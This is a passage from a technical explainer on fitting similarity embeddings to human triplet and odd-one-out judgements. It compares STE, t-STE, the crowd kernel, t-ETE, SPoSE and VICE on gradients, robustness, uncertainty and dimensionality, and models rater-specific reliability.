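All three models predict *b* at either map size. Under STE, however, the small map implies that raters often disagree, while the large one implies that they are nearly unanimous. Scaling the map doesn't change the order of the distances, so its size under STE can encode how consistent the answers are. Size has no effect on the probabilities in the crowd kernel without μ. Under t-STE it has a limited effect, since the probability for this map never passes 0.667, however large the map grows.

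In the candle map from the introduction, candle is at 0, candlelight at 1 and lamp at 3. The squared distances from candle are 1 and 9, so STE gives candlelight a probability of 0.9997. Shrinking the map to about a third of its size, without changing its shape, would match the 70% who chose candlelight. The crowd kernel gives 0.9 at every size, so the shape would have to change, with lamp moving from 3 to about 1.5.

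One number cannot describe every kind of inconsistency. STE assumes that raters split on near-ties and agree when one option is clearly closer. If two groups of raters disagree about a question whose options seem very different to both groups, no single map size will fit both that question and the easy ones. All four methods also assume that all raters share one map, though models with rater-specific parameters relax that assumption.

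An STE map can also grow too large. If a map agrees with every training answer, enlarging it always raises the fitted probabilities of those answers and lowers the training loss. This is most likely with few answers and many dimensions, and it produces probabilities that are far too extreme. Accuracy doesn't detect the problem. If people split 70/30 on a question, predicting the majority answer with probability 0.667 or 0.982 is right 70% of the time either way, but the log losses are 0.61 and 1.22, and a 50/50 prediction has a log loss of 0.69. A researcher who needs probabilities should therefore track log loss on held-out answers during fitting, and stop early or penalise large maps if it starts to rise.

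### Following the gradient

The log loss of one answer under STE is

$$L = -\ln p = \ln\left(1 + e^{D_b - D_c}\right)$$

Raising $D_b$ slightly increases the loss at a rate of 1 − *p*, and raising $D_c$ lowers it at the same rate. Since $D_b = \lVert x_a - x_b \rVert^2$, where *x* stands for a point's coordinates, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} = 2(1-p)(x_b - x_a)$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c} = -2(1-p)(x_c - x_a)$$

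$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a} = 2(1-p)(x_c - x_b)$$

Gradient descent moves each point a small step against its gradient. The chosen option moves towards the anchor, the other option moves away from it, and the anchor moves in the direction from *c* to *b*. If the model already gave the answer a high probability, 1 − *p* is near zero and the points barely move.

Suppose *n* people answer the same question and *k* of them choose *b*. Each answer of *b* contributes a factor of 1 − *p*, and each answer of *c* contributes −*p*. The total is *k*(1 − *p*) − (*n* − *k*)*p* = *k* − *np*, which is zero when *p* = *k*/*n*. For the candle question, the forces balance at *p* = 0.7.

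On the candle map, where *p* is 0.9997, the 20 answers give a factor of 14 − 20*p*, or about −6. The factor is negative because the map gives the more popular answer too high a probability. One step with a step size of 0.01 moves candle from 0 to 0.24, candlelight from 1 to 1.12 and lamp from 3 to 2.64. This contracts the map and lowers *p* to 0.993. Further steps bring it down to 0.7. With real data, most questions have only one answer, and the balancing happens across many questions that share the same objects.

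A whole fit goes as follows.

1. Give every object random coordinates near the origin. All distances are then small, and under STE every probability starts near one half.
2. Calculate *p* for each answer, or for a random batch of answers if there are too many.
3. Add up the gradients for each object, and move it a small step.
4. Repeat until the loss stops falling.
5. Start again from other random coordinates, and keep the map with the lowest loss.

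Van der Maaten and Weinberger allowed up to 1,000 rounds of optimisation. cblearn, a Python package that implements these methods, has the same default limit and offers two standard optimisers that adjust their steps as they run. The final map need not be chosen by its loss. *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (2026), a paper on medical evidence, kept the map that contradicted the smallest share of triplets. That makes sense for a method with a margin and no probabilities, but with STE it would discard the information about how much the distances differ.

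### When random starts can go wrong

None of these losses is convex in the coordinates, so the result can depend on the random start. With a convex loss, any point where the loss stops falling is the lowest point overall, and the loss midway between two points is never higher than at both of them. STE breaks this second rule. Multiplying every coordinate of a well-fitting map by −1 leaves all distances unchanged, so the flipped map fits equally well. Halfway between the two maps, every object sits at the origin and every probability is one half, so the loss is higher there than at either map.

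The margin penalty and STE have convex versions, which optimise a table *K* instead of the coordinates. Each entry $K_{ab}$ is the inner product of the coordinates of *a* and *b*, and the coordinates can be recovered afterwards. Squared distances are linear in these entries, $D_b = K_{aa} - 2K_{ab} + K_{bb}$, and both losses are convex functions of the squared distances. The crowd kernel and t-STE have no such versions, but Tamuz and colleagues describe a convex alternative to the crowd kernel, which uses $e^{K_{ab}}$ and $e^{K_{ac}}$ in place of the distances. On their sphere, this is equivalent to STE with the squared distances halved. They found that it fitted the answers well but chose poor questions for adaptive collection, because it favoured extreme comparisons. For example, to find out whether someone's hair has length *x* or *x* + 1, it would compare that person with a bald person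 and someone with hair of length 2*x* + 1.

The convex problem has a table of *n*² entries instead of *n*·*d* coordinates, or 3.4 million entries for the 1,854 THINGS objects, and it does not limit the number of dimensions. Limiting them directly would make the problem non-convex, so researchers penalise the size of *K* and drop the minor dimensions at the end. In the gloss data, two dimensions held over 95% of the variance, and dropping the rest raised the test error by only half a point.

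Tamuz and colleagues proved a guarantee for one non-convex version of the fitting problem. If the answers really follow the crowd-kernel formula for some table, gradient descent on the full table eventually reaches an average loss as close to that table's as one likes. The theorem does not cover the version they mostly ran, which moves a few coordinates per object. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) contains a proof that, in the worst case, it is computationally hard to satisfy a share of triplets that exceeds the trivial 50% by any fixed amount. The proof starts from a graph of arrows between objects and turns each arrow into a triplet, using the same anchor for all of them. Satisfying as many triplets as possible then means ranking the objects so that as many arrows as possible point the same way, which is a known hard problem.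 People's answers about objects such as neckties are unlikely to have the structure of those graphs.

In experiments, however, Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2023) compared ten algorithms and found that simple non-convex methods did best. Their paper, *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, attributes this to many of these methods avoiding poor local optima. Trying a few random starts is still a useful precaution and takes little computation.

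### How hard a minority answer pulls

The six people who chose lamp contradict the candle map. The next table gives the penalty for one of their answers on the original map and on one twice as large. The last three rows are log losses.

| Method | Penalty for "lamp" | Penalty on the doubled map |
|---|---|---|
| Margin penalty | 9.0 | 33.0 |
| Crowd kernel (μ = 0) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| STE | 8.0 | 32.0 |
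| t-STE (α = 1) | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Under STE, a strongly violated answer adds about as much to the loss as it does under the margin penalty. Both the loss and the force on the objects grow without limit as the violation grows. At the map's original size, one answer pulls lamp towards candle with a force of 6 under STE, 0.6 under the crowd kernel and 0.5 under t-STE. Doubling the map's size raises the force to 12 under STE and lowers it to about 0.3 under the other two. The crowd kernel can still push hard on an unchosen object that is very close to the anchor, especially if μ is small, whereas under t-STE that push is always moderate.

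Van der Maaten and Weinberger describe STE differently. They write that its gradient is nearly zero when an answer is strongly violated, and they present this as a strength, since such answers probably come from people with unusual preferences. Their description fits a method that maximises the sum of the probabilities. However, the formula they print maximises the sum of the log-probabilities, and taking logs removes the factor of *p* that would have made the gradient vanish. Programmers have implemented both. A Julia version of t-STE by kmundnic (2018) can turn the logarithm off. In cblearn's source code, the default optimiser uses the log loss with a gradient that still contains the extra factor of *p*. When the map is too confident about a question on which people are split, following that gradient makes it even more confident, although less confidence would reduce the loss. The package's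 other option differentiates the loss automatically, which avoids the mismatch.

Amid, Vlassis and Warmuth (2016), in *Low-dimensional Data Embedding via Robust Ranking*, blame the uncapped log loss for the poor results of STE and t-STE on noisy data. Their alternative, t-ETE, limits what any one answer can cost. Written in terms of *p*, the loss is

$$\frac{1 - p^{\,t-1}}{t-1}$$

with *t* between 1 and 2. It can never exceed 1/(*t* − 1). As *t* approaches 1 it becomes the ordinary log loss, and at *t* = 2 it is simply 1 − *p*.

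The tests of t-ETE used two image collections, with 100 triplets per image generated from distances between the images, and a random share of the training answers reversed. The other methods began to lose accuracy as soon as any answers were reversed, while t-ETE was almost unaffected until the share reached about 15%. In a separate demonstration with 6,000 handwritten digits, reversing 20% of the answers left t-STE without a meaningful map but hardly changed the t-ETE map.

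This robustness is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know how people divide. Suppose a question splits 70/30 and the map can assign any probability to the majority answer. The log loss is lowest at 0.7. With *t* = 1.7, the value Amid and colleagues used in their noise tests, the capped loss is lowest at about 0.94, and with *t* = 2 it is lowest at 1. The more tightly the loss is capped, the closer the model comes to predicting only the majority answer.

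Whether to discount minority answers depends on who gave them. Reversing answers at random imitates careless clicking, which is equally common on easy and hard questions. STE handles such errors poorly because its formula gives them almost no probability on easy questions, so a cap is a reasonable fix. But the people who matched mallet with tambourine were not clicking at random, and a method that discounts their answers will overstate how much the crowd agrees.

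### Digits and musicians

Van der Maaten and Weinberger compared the four methods on two datasets. For the first, they generated 100,000 triplets from 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Each triplet's anchor was a random image, one option was among its 50 nearest neighbours in pixel distance, and the other was any image further away. They fitted each map to nine tenths of the triplets and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating through all ten parts.

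In two dimensions, all the methods predicted between 63% and 66% of the held-out triplets, with t-STE slightly ahead. An image's nearest neighbour on the map was a different digit 66% of the time with t-STE and over 80% of the time with every other method. Random guessing among ten digits would be wrong about 90% of the time, so the t-STE map classified digits poorly and the others did only slightly better than chance.

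Much of the difference comes from answers that the map already satisfies. When a rater chooses candlelight on the candle map, the pull on candlelight is about 250 times as strong under t-STE as under STE, which has nearly stopped moving it. So t-STE keeps drawing similar objects together and pushing dissimilar ones apart, unless other answers conflict with this. In maps of 5,000 digits, all four methods violated about 20% of the triplets, but only t-STE separated some of the digits well.

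The second dataset came from a web survey in which 1,032 people gave 22,310 answers about the similarity of musicians. The researchers first removed inconsistent triplets, keeping 9,107 triplets about 400 artists. All the methods except STE again did about equally well on held-out triplets, and t-STE was best at placing artists next to others of the same genre. Amid and colleagues later reported genre errors of 63% for t-STE and 52% for t-ETE on the music data.

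Neither experiment tests how the methods handle disagreement. The digit triplets contained none because they came from a fixed distance, and cleaning the music data removed the answers that contradicted each other. The experiments do show that maps with almost the same predictive accuracy can have very different neighbourhoods, so a researcher who plans to look for clusters has reason to prefer t-STE. Van der Maaten and Weinberger scored predictions only as right or wrong, so their results do not show whether t-STE's probabilities are also better.

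### Later comparisons

Researchers do not agree on a best method. *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis* reports that soft ordinal embedding was the most stable method in a comparison by Vankadara and colleagues, and did consistently better across a wide range of scenarios. It uses a margin, like the 2007 method, but moves the coordinates directly. It gives no probabilities, so it suits a researcher who wants an accurate map more than one who wants to know how raters split.

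Haghiri and colleagues nonetheless preferred t-STE for estimating perceptual scales, citing their results and years of experience with these algorithms. When they simulated answers from points in a cube, they found that the algorithms often performed very similarly, so they reported results for only one. The crowd kernel also remains in use. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) fits it to similarity judgements from language models.

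These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tasks and data. The choice among the better methods seems to matter little for predicting which answer is more popular, but it could matter a lot for predicting the size of the majority, as the table with the two map sizes suggests. Held-out log loss is the natural way to choose among them.

### How firmly the answers fix each position

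A fitted map gives every object an exact position, even an object that appeared in only three questions. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg, 2019) presents two ways to estimate how reliable these positions are.

For their bootstrap, the researchers draw a random 40% of the triplets, fit a map to them, and repeat this 20 times. The maps differ in size and angle, so they rotate and rescale them to match one another as closely as possible. An object that lands in much the same place every time has a well-determined position.

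The Bayesian method multiplies a prior, a bell curve for each coordinate, by the STE probabilities of the answers. The product is a distribution over whole maps. A random walk starting at the ordinary STE map draws 500 samples from this distribution. The prior mainly sets the map's scale, and so keeps the map from growing without limit when it satisfies every answer.

Either way, the result is a collection of maps. For each pair of objects, Lohaus and colleagues take the mean distance $\bar{\rho}$ and standard deviation σ across the collection. They then estimate the probability that *b* really is closer to *a* than *c* is:

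$$\pi = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar{\rho}_{ac} - \bar{\rho}_{ab}}{\sigma_{ac} + \sigma_{ab}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *b* is at a distance of 1.0 ± 0.2 and *c* at 1.5 ± 0.3, the fraction is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and π is 0.84. A researcher can decline to predict when π is too close to one half, which lowers the error rate on the remaining questions.

π is easy to confuse with the choice probability *p*. Collecting more answers to the candle question removes the uncertainty that π measures, but not the disagreement between people. π approaches 1 as it becomes certain that candlelight is closer on the map, while *p* settles at 0.7 because 30% of people still choose lamp.

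In simulations with 50 points in a plane, the uncertainty estimates from both methods rose with noise and fell as triplets were added, as did the error of the map. Lohaus and colleagues call the estimates well calibrated on this basis, but the term usually has the stricter meaning that events given a probability of 0.84 happen 84% of the time. The bootstrap in particular seems likely to overstate the uncertainty. The formula adds the two standard deviations, which gives the largest possible standard deviation of the difference. Small subsamples also vary more than the full dataset would. For a quantity that behaves like an average, 40% subsamples exaggerate the uncertainty by about a fifth, and 10% subsamples triple it.

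The researchers used 10% subsamples in a simulation of perception. Fifty simulated observers each answered 100 questions about 20 stimuli, and each had their own curve relating the stimulus to what they perceived. The more these curves differed, the wider the error bars on the fitted positions. Wide error bars can therefore come from disagreement between people or from too few answers, and the width alone does not show which.

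The uncertainty estimates can also help choose the number of dimensions, which the training loss cannot do because it keeps falling as dimensions are added. In a test where the true number was three, the bootstrap's average uncertainty was lowest at three, while the Bayesian estimate fell until three and then stayed flat. Using the estimates to select the most uncertain questions to ask next improved triplet prediction a little but did not improve classification or clustering.

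Neither method can detect a badly chosen formula. If people's choices do not follow STE, all 500 maps will have the same error and may closely resemble one another. The bootstrap also resamples triplets as if they were independent, so when each rater contributes hundreds of answers, resampling whole raters would be safer.

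## Fitting odd-one-out answers with readable dimensions

Rotating a map fitted with STE or t-STE leaves every distance unchanged, so its axes need not line up with properties such as size or colour. This does not matter for predicting answers, but psychologists usually want to know which properties people were comparing. Zheng, Baker and colleagues developed sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE) for this purpose in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). Muttenthaler and colleagues later revised it as variational interpretable concept embeddings (VICE). In both methods, an object's coordinates are never negative and are mostly close to zero.

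### From object vectors to three probabilities

SPoSE and VICE measure similarity with a dot product instead of a distance. To calculate it, multiply the two objects' values on each dimension and add up the results:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

A dimension adds to the similarity of two objects only if both have a value above zero on it.

An odd-one-out question about objects *i*, *j* and *k* contains three pairs, and choosing the odd one out is equivalent to choosing the most similar pair. The model therefore has to turn three similarities into three probabilities. Taking exponentials makes them all positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1:

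$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

This formula, the softmax, also follows from a simple model in which a rater perceives each pair's similarity with some random error and picks the pair that seems most similar. If the three errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly the ones above. Zheng and colleagues intend the randomness to cover both one person's inconsistency and differences between people, and do not try to separate the two.

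They give the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine. With some invented values:

| Object | Food | Drink | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Red wine | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The dot products are

- tomato and milk: 1.5 × 1 + 0 × 1.2 + 1 × 0 = 1.5
- tomato and wine: 1.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.75
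- milk and wine: 1 × 0.5 + 1.2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1 = 2.3

Their exponentials are 4.48, 5.75 and 9.97, which add up to 20.2. The model therefore predicts that 49% of raters will pair the milk with the wine, making the tomato the odd one out, while 28% will pair the tomato with the wine and 22% will pair it with the milk.

A table has zero on all three dimensions. If it replaces the wine, the tomato and milk still have a similarity of 1.5, but the other two pairs have a similarity of zero. The probability of pairing tomato with milk rises to 4.48/(4.48 + 1 + 1), or 69%.

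As with STE, the size of the coordinates reflects how consistent the answers are. Doubling every coordinate would quadruple the dot products and raise that 69% to over 99%. With dot products, an object can be more similar to something else than to itself. If two foods have values of 1 and 2 on a single food dimension, the first has a similarity of 1 with itself and 2 with the other. Zheng and colleagues also tried distances instead of dot products and got similar but slightly worse results.

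### Why people can often name the dimensions

Rotating the axes does not change dot products either, so the formula alone would give no more readable axes than STE does. The axes are more readable because the model also forbids negative coordinates and penalizes the sum of the coordinates. If two objects at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are turned by 45 degrees, one lands at (0.71, 0.71) and the other gets a negative coordinate, which is forbidden. The penalty also discourages the turn, because the coordinates of the object at (0.71, 0.71) add up to 1.41 instead of the original 1.

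Non-negative dimensions are also simpler to interpret. If coordinates could be negative, two objects at −2 would gain as much similarity from a dimension as two objects at +2, so both ends would need a name. One dimension could also cancel out another's contribution. Without negative values, each dimension can only add similarity, and zero means the property is absent or irrelevant. Researchers can then name a dimension by looking for what the objects with the highest values have in common. The zeros also keep each object's list of properties short. In the embedding that Zheng and colleagues fitted to THINGS, the median object had non-zero values on 14 of 49 dimensions.

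To check what the dimensions meant, they predicted each one from properties that people had listed for the same objects in an earlier study, such as "is red" and "made of wood". The median correlation between the predicted and actual dimensions was 0.58. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, found that people could accurately rate objects along the dimensions, which suggests that the dimensions made sense to them.

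### SPoSE

SPoSE starts with more dimensions than it should need and fills them with random values. It then adjusts the values to minimise

$$-\sum_{s=1}^{m} \ln p_s \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,f} x_{if}$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer in question *s*. The first part is the log loss, summed over the *m* answers instead of averaged, and the second is a penalty on the sum of all the coordinates. (Zheng and colleagues print the first part without its minus sign, but minimising that would make the observed answers as improbable as possible.) They tried 16 values of λ and kept the one with the lowest log loss on a tenth of the answers that they had held back.

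The penalty also reduces the number of dimensions. Suppose two dimensions are identical, so that an object with value *x* on one also has *x* on the other. Replacing them with a single dimension with values of √2·*x* gives the same dot products, but lowers each object's contribution to the penalty from 2*x* to about 1.41*x*. A penalty on the squared coordinates would not change, since *x*² + *x*² equals (√2·*x*)².

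On the early THINGS data, SPoSE began with 90 dimensions. After 1,000 passes through the answers, the researchers dropped the dimensions whose average value had shrunk below 0.02, leaving 49. They then ran the method 11 more times from different random starts. The runs ended with between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 of a run's dimensions had a correlation of at least 0.8 with a dimension in any other run.

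The disadvantage of merging is that SPoSE can combine two different properties that usually occur together, such as being green and being a plant. Zheng and colleagues reply that the data may not be enough to separate such properties anyway, and that a few merged dimensions may be easier to read than many similar ones.

### VICE, step by step

Muttenthaler and colleagues object that the 0.02 threshold is arbitrary and that SPoSE has no rule for when to stop training. They also object to penalising the sum of the coordinates, which is equivalent to assuming in advance that the values follow an exponential distribution, with ever fewer objects at higher values. In the two largest SPoSE dimensions, many objects instead clustered tightly at zero, and the rest were spread thinly over a wide range of higher values.

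VICE replaces the exponential with a *spike-and-slab prior*, a mixture of two bell curves centred on zero:

$$p(x) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,0,\,\sigma_{\text{spike}}^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,0,\,\sigma_{\text{slab}}^2)$$

The narrow spike describes properties that do not apply to an object, and the wide slab describes how strongly the others apply. The best settings for THINGS were 0.125 for the spike's width, 0.5 for the slab's and 0.6 for π. These settings, and the best λ for SPoSE in the same experiment, determine how hard each method pushes a coordinate towards zero:

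| Value of the coordinate | Push in SPoSE | Push in VICE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 5.75 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 5.75 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 8.0 |

VICE pushes values toward zero most strongly when they are small but not quite zero, then eases off. Muttenthaler and colleagues worried that SPoSE might shrink an object's most important values too much. VICE only partly addresses this worry, because above about 1.4 it pushes harder than SPoSE does.

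The other big change is that VICE estimates a range for each coordinate instead of one number. Fitting goes as follows.

1. Give every coordinate a mean μ and a spread σ, which describe a bell curve of plausible values. With 100 starting dimensions, THINGS needs 185,400 of each.
2. For each batch of answers, draw one value from every bell curve by calculating μ + σε, where ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Set negative draws to zero.
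3. Calculate the softmax probabilities from these draws, and then the loss. Since ε does not depend on μ or σ, the gradient shows how changing each of them would affect the loss, and the program adjusts both.
4. Count the useful dimensions. The probability that an object's value on a dimension is above zero is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean of 0.5 with a spread of 0.2 gives 0.99, and a mean of 0.2 with the same spread gives 0.84. The object counts if the probability is at least 0.95, after a correction for testing many objects at once. A dimension is useful if more than five objects count.
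5. Stop when the number of useful dimensions has stayed the same for 500 passes through the data, and delete the rest.
6. To predict an answer, average the softmax probabilities over many draws. Muttenthaler and colleagues used 50 on THINGS.

The loss in step 3 has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\big[\ln q(X) - \ln p(X)\big] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\ln p_s$$

Here *X* is the set of values drawn, *q* is their density under the current bell curves, and *p*(*X*) is their density under the prior. The term with *q* widens the bell curves, while fitting the answers narrows them wherever a wrong value would make the predictions worse. The first part shrinks as the number of answers *m* grows, so the prior matters most in small datasets.

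The limit of five objects comes from studies in which people list the properties of things, so it is still a convention. It is also much stricter for small sets, since six objects are 0.3% of THINGS but a sixth of a set of 36 foods. The stopping rule makes sure that the number of dimensions has settled, but it does not check whether predictions of new answers have begun to get worse.

### What the spread measures

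The spread of a coordinate measures uncertainty about an embedding that all the raters share. It does not by itself model differences between people.

This uncertainty, like the uncertainty that Lohaus and colleagues estimate for positions on a map, shrinks as answers accumulate, even if people disagree as much as before. The softmax probabilities reflect the disagreement, as they would in SPoSE.

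Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that a probabilistic embedding could be useful if people's representations of an object vary at random, and they planned to adapt the method to individual differences. But they fitted VICE without information about who gave which answer. It draws new coordinates for each batch, whereas a model of individuals would have to use the same coordinates for all of one person's answers. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) describes SPoSE and VICE as pooling about 10,000 people into a single embedding.

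### Twenty random starts on three datasets

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the methods on THINGS, on a set of 2,372 adjectives and on 36 foods. They started each method from 20 random sets of coordinates and, to keep the comparison fair, ran every fit for 2,000 passes instead of using the new stopping rule. They called a dimension reproducible if its correlation with its best matches in the other 19 fits averaged above 0.8.

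| Dataset | Dimensions, VICE | Dimensions, SPoSE | Reproducible, VICE | Reproducible, SPoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 44 | 52 | 87% | 81% |
| Adjectives | 21 | 22 | 77% | 72% |
| Foods | 5 | 16 | 87% | 63% |

The differences on THINGS and the foods were statistically significant, but the differences in the means for the adjectives were not. With the full training data, the two methods' accuracies were within about half a percentage point of each other on every dataset. On THINGS and the adjectives, where the researchers had enough repeats to check, the two methods' probabilities were also about equally good.

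These percentages make VICE look slightly better than it is. On THINGS, 87% of VICE's 44 dimensions is about 38, and 81% of SPoSE's 52 is about 42, so SPoSE found at least as many reproducible dimensions, along with more unreliable ones. On the foods, SPoSE found about ten reproducible dimensions and VICE found four or five. VICE is better for a researcher who wants to trust each dimension in a single fit, but it may leave out some real ones, especially when the set is so small that few properties apply to more than five objects.

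VICE's advantage over SPoSE is clearest when there is little training data. When trained on 5% of the THINGS training set, or roughly 70,000 answers, SPoSE was only slightly better than guessing. With 10%, its results varied a lot depending on the random start and on which answers it received. VICE was much better than guessing at both sizes, and its results varied little.

Many experiments are smaller still. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* applied a version of VICE for anchored questions to 4,872 answers about 30 wood veneer samples. It found between 4 and 14 dimensions, depending on the prior and training settings, and the researchers chose a fit with nine. The similarities between samples in that fit correlated closely with those in the next four best fits (mean correlation 0.92). So a few thousand answers can give fairly stable similarities, but it would be unwise to read much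 into the number of dimensions.

### More answers, more dimensions

When THINGS grew from 1.46 to 4.70 million answers, the number of SPoSE dimensions grew from 49 to 66. Before collecting the new answers, Hebart and colleagues had fitted SPoSE to parts of the old dataset and extrapolated from the results. They predicted about 66.5 dimensions for 4.5 to 5 million answers and a final plateau of around 67.5. Accuracy barely changed, from 64.6% for the old embedding to 64.1% for the new one.

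Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones. A dimension that had mixed plants with the colour green became two, and others became narrower, for example going from food to dessert. This is expected from SPoSE's penalty, which merges similar dimensions until there is enough evidence to keep them apart.

Such changes barely affect accuracy on random questions. A dessert dimension can affect an answer only if at least two of the three objects are desserts. If 50 of the 1,854 objects were desserts, about 0.2% of random questions would include two or more. Even if the new dimension raised accuracy on those questions by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.04 points, well within the margins of about 0.2 points that Hebart and colleagues report. The benefit appeared in their tests of similarity within categories.

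Choosing the smallest number of dimensions that reaches the best overall accuracy would therefore discard distinctions that people do make. However, accuracy that stays flat as dimensions are added cannot show that the extra dimensions are real either. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) instead calculated how often people in the THINGS data had kept each pair together, then looked for non-negative coordinates whose dot products reproduced those proportions. To choose the number of dimensions, they hid some of the proportions and tested how well embeddings of different sizes predicted them. The proportions depend on one another, so once enough of them are visible, they largely determine the hidden ones, and the test can favour too many dimensions. They therefore fitted each embedding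 to only a sparse selection of the proportions.

Mahner and colleagues warn that surplus dimensions can fit noise and still look meaningful, so being able to name a dimension is weak evidence that it reflects more than noise. Finding it again from other random starts is only somewhat stronger evidence, because every start uses the same answers. Testing the dimension on new answers to questions that depend on it would be more convincing.

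There may be no single correct number of dimensions. Gauthaman (2025) reports that the 66 dimensions correlate with one another and that their covariance spectrum follows a power law. This means the variation along successive independent directions shrinks steadily, with no sudden drop that would mark a natural cutoff.

### Thirty-six dimensions for materials

*Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) took SPoSE beyond objects, to photographs of materials such as wool, granite and jelly. It drew on 1.87 million answers from about 5,000 online workers, who judged which of two materials was more similar to an anchor. With an anchor *a* and options *b* and *c*, nobody can choose the pair *b* and *c*, so its term drops out of the softmax:

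$$p_{ab} = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ab}} + e^{S_{ac}}}$$

The researchers started with 90 dimensions and kept 36. In 50 further fits from random starts, 34 of the 36 reappeared with an average correlation above 0.8. Removing a random 18% of the materials, which also removed about 45% of the answers, lowered these correlations by only 0.07 on average.

To name the dimensions, the researchers showed 20 other people photographs ranging from high to low on each one. The names included "mineral", "viscous", "grainy" and "hot", as well as several colours. The three most common labels for a dimension made up 81% of the labels people gave on average, but only 15% for one dimension. The researchers advise against treating the labels as perfect summaries.

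They also tested how many dimensions each photograph needed by setting its smallest values to zero one at a time. Five to nine dimensions per photograph were enough to keep 95% to 99% of the model's predictive performance, though the dimensions differed between photographs. A picture of smoke, for example, had high values mainly on "cloudy", "bulbous", "white" and "grainy".

An embedding like this covers only the photographs in the study. To extend it, the researchers trained a simple regression to predict the 36 values from the output of CLIP, a neural network that processes images and text. For 48 new photographs, the predicted similarities had a correlation of 0.79 with people's judgements.

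The choice of photographs and people still affects the dimensions. "Mineral" was the most widespread dimension, scoring above zero for almost all the photographs, partly because the set contained many minerals, according to the researchers. They left out food and expect that it would have added dimensions. They also suggest that botanists may have more dimensions for telling plant materials apart, which an embedding fitted to the pooled answers of ordinary online workers would probably miss.

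## Modelling why different people give different answers

The embeddings described so far predict the same probabilities for everyone. Researchers can model people separately by letting raters differ in how consistently they follow a shared map, how much weight they put on each dimension, or which map they use. A model that allows more variation between people has to estimate more from each person's answers.

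### One map and one level of noise

STE has a single noise level, set by the size of the map, so raters are interchangeable in the model. Under STE, a person's second answer to the same triplet should match their first no more often than a stranger's answer would.

Researchers can check this roughly without fitting a model. Suppose everyone has a 70% chance of giving the majority answer to each of 100 questions. By chance alone, the share of majority answers would vary between raters with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so a careful rater who gives the majority answer only 45% of the time probably differs from the others in some lasting way. One shared map seems to be enough for the distorted landscape photographs of Haghiri and colleagues, where other people's maps predicted a person's answers almost as well as that person's own map did, but it is not enough for THINGS, where people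 agree with themselves far more than with each other.

### A reliability for each rater

The smallest change is to give each rater *r* one extra number, a reliability $w_r$, which multiplies the difference between the squared distances:

$$p_r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,w_r (D_b - D_c)}}$$

If the squared distance to *b* is 1 less than the squared distance to *c*, a rater with a reliability of 2 chooses *b* 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. A rater with a reliability of zero clicks at random, and one with a negative reliability tends to choose the option that is further away.

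The data cannot determine both the map's scale and the overall level of the raters' reliabilities. Doubling every coordinate multiplies all squared distances by four, and dividing every reliability by four cancels this exactly, so both versions predict the same answers. Researchers therefore have to fix one of the two, for example by making the reliabilities average 1, and only the ratios between raters' reliabilities are meaningful.

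Reliability also changes how the map is fitted, because each answer's effect on the objects' positions is multiplied by $w_r$. Suppose we know that either *b* or *c* is closer by 1, but not which. One answer from the rater with a reliability of 2 then provides as much evidence as four answers from raters with a reliability of 0.5.

The same idea is well established for ranking, where people say which of two items is better, harder or larger. In Thurstone's 1927 model, each item has a score, and a rater perceives the scores with random error. The Bradley–Terry model is a version with Gumbel errors. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives each rater their own error size. In the Bradley–Terry case, this gives the formula above, with a difference in scores instead of a difference in squared distances.

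An older method, CrowdBT, assumes instead that all raters perceive the items equally well but sometimes give the opposite answer. If η is the probability that a rater does not flip, the choice probability becomes η*p* + (1 − η)(1 − *p*). On a question with a gap of 1, a rater with η = 0.8 picks the favoured item 64% of the time, close to the 62% for a rater with a reliability of 0.5. With a gap of 10, the first rater picks it 80% of the time and the second 99%. Flipping therefore better describes carelessness, which affects easy questions too, and reliability better describes imprecise judgement.

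In simulations with nine raters and 20 items, Jin and colleagues measured how well the estimated ranking matched the true one (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match). When three raters were very accurate and six were poor, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached 0.88, while the version with reliabilities reached 0.96, about the same as CrowdBT. When all nine raters were equally accurate, the extra parameters did not help.

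The gains with real people were smaller. When 199 online workers compared the populations of 15 countries, the ordinary model scored 0.752, CrowdBT 0.771 and the reliability model 0.790, equivalent to ordering 92, 93 and 94 of the 105 pairs correctly. On the reading difficulty of 490 texts, they scored 0.347, 0.374 and 0.376. These are each method's best results over several settings, so they may be slightly too high.

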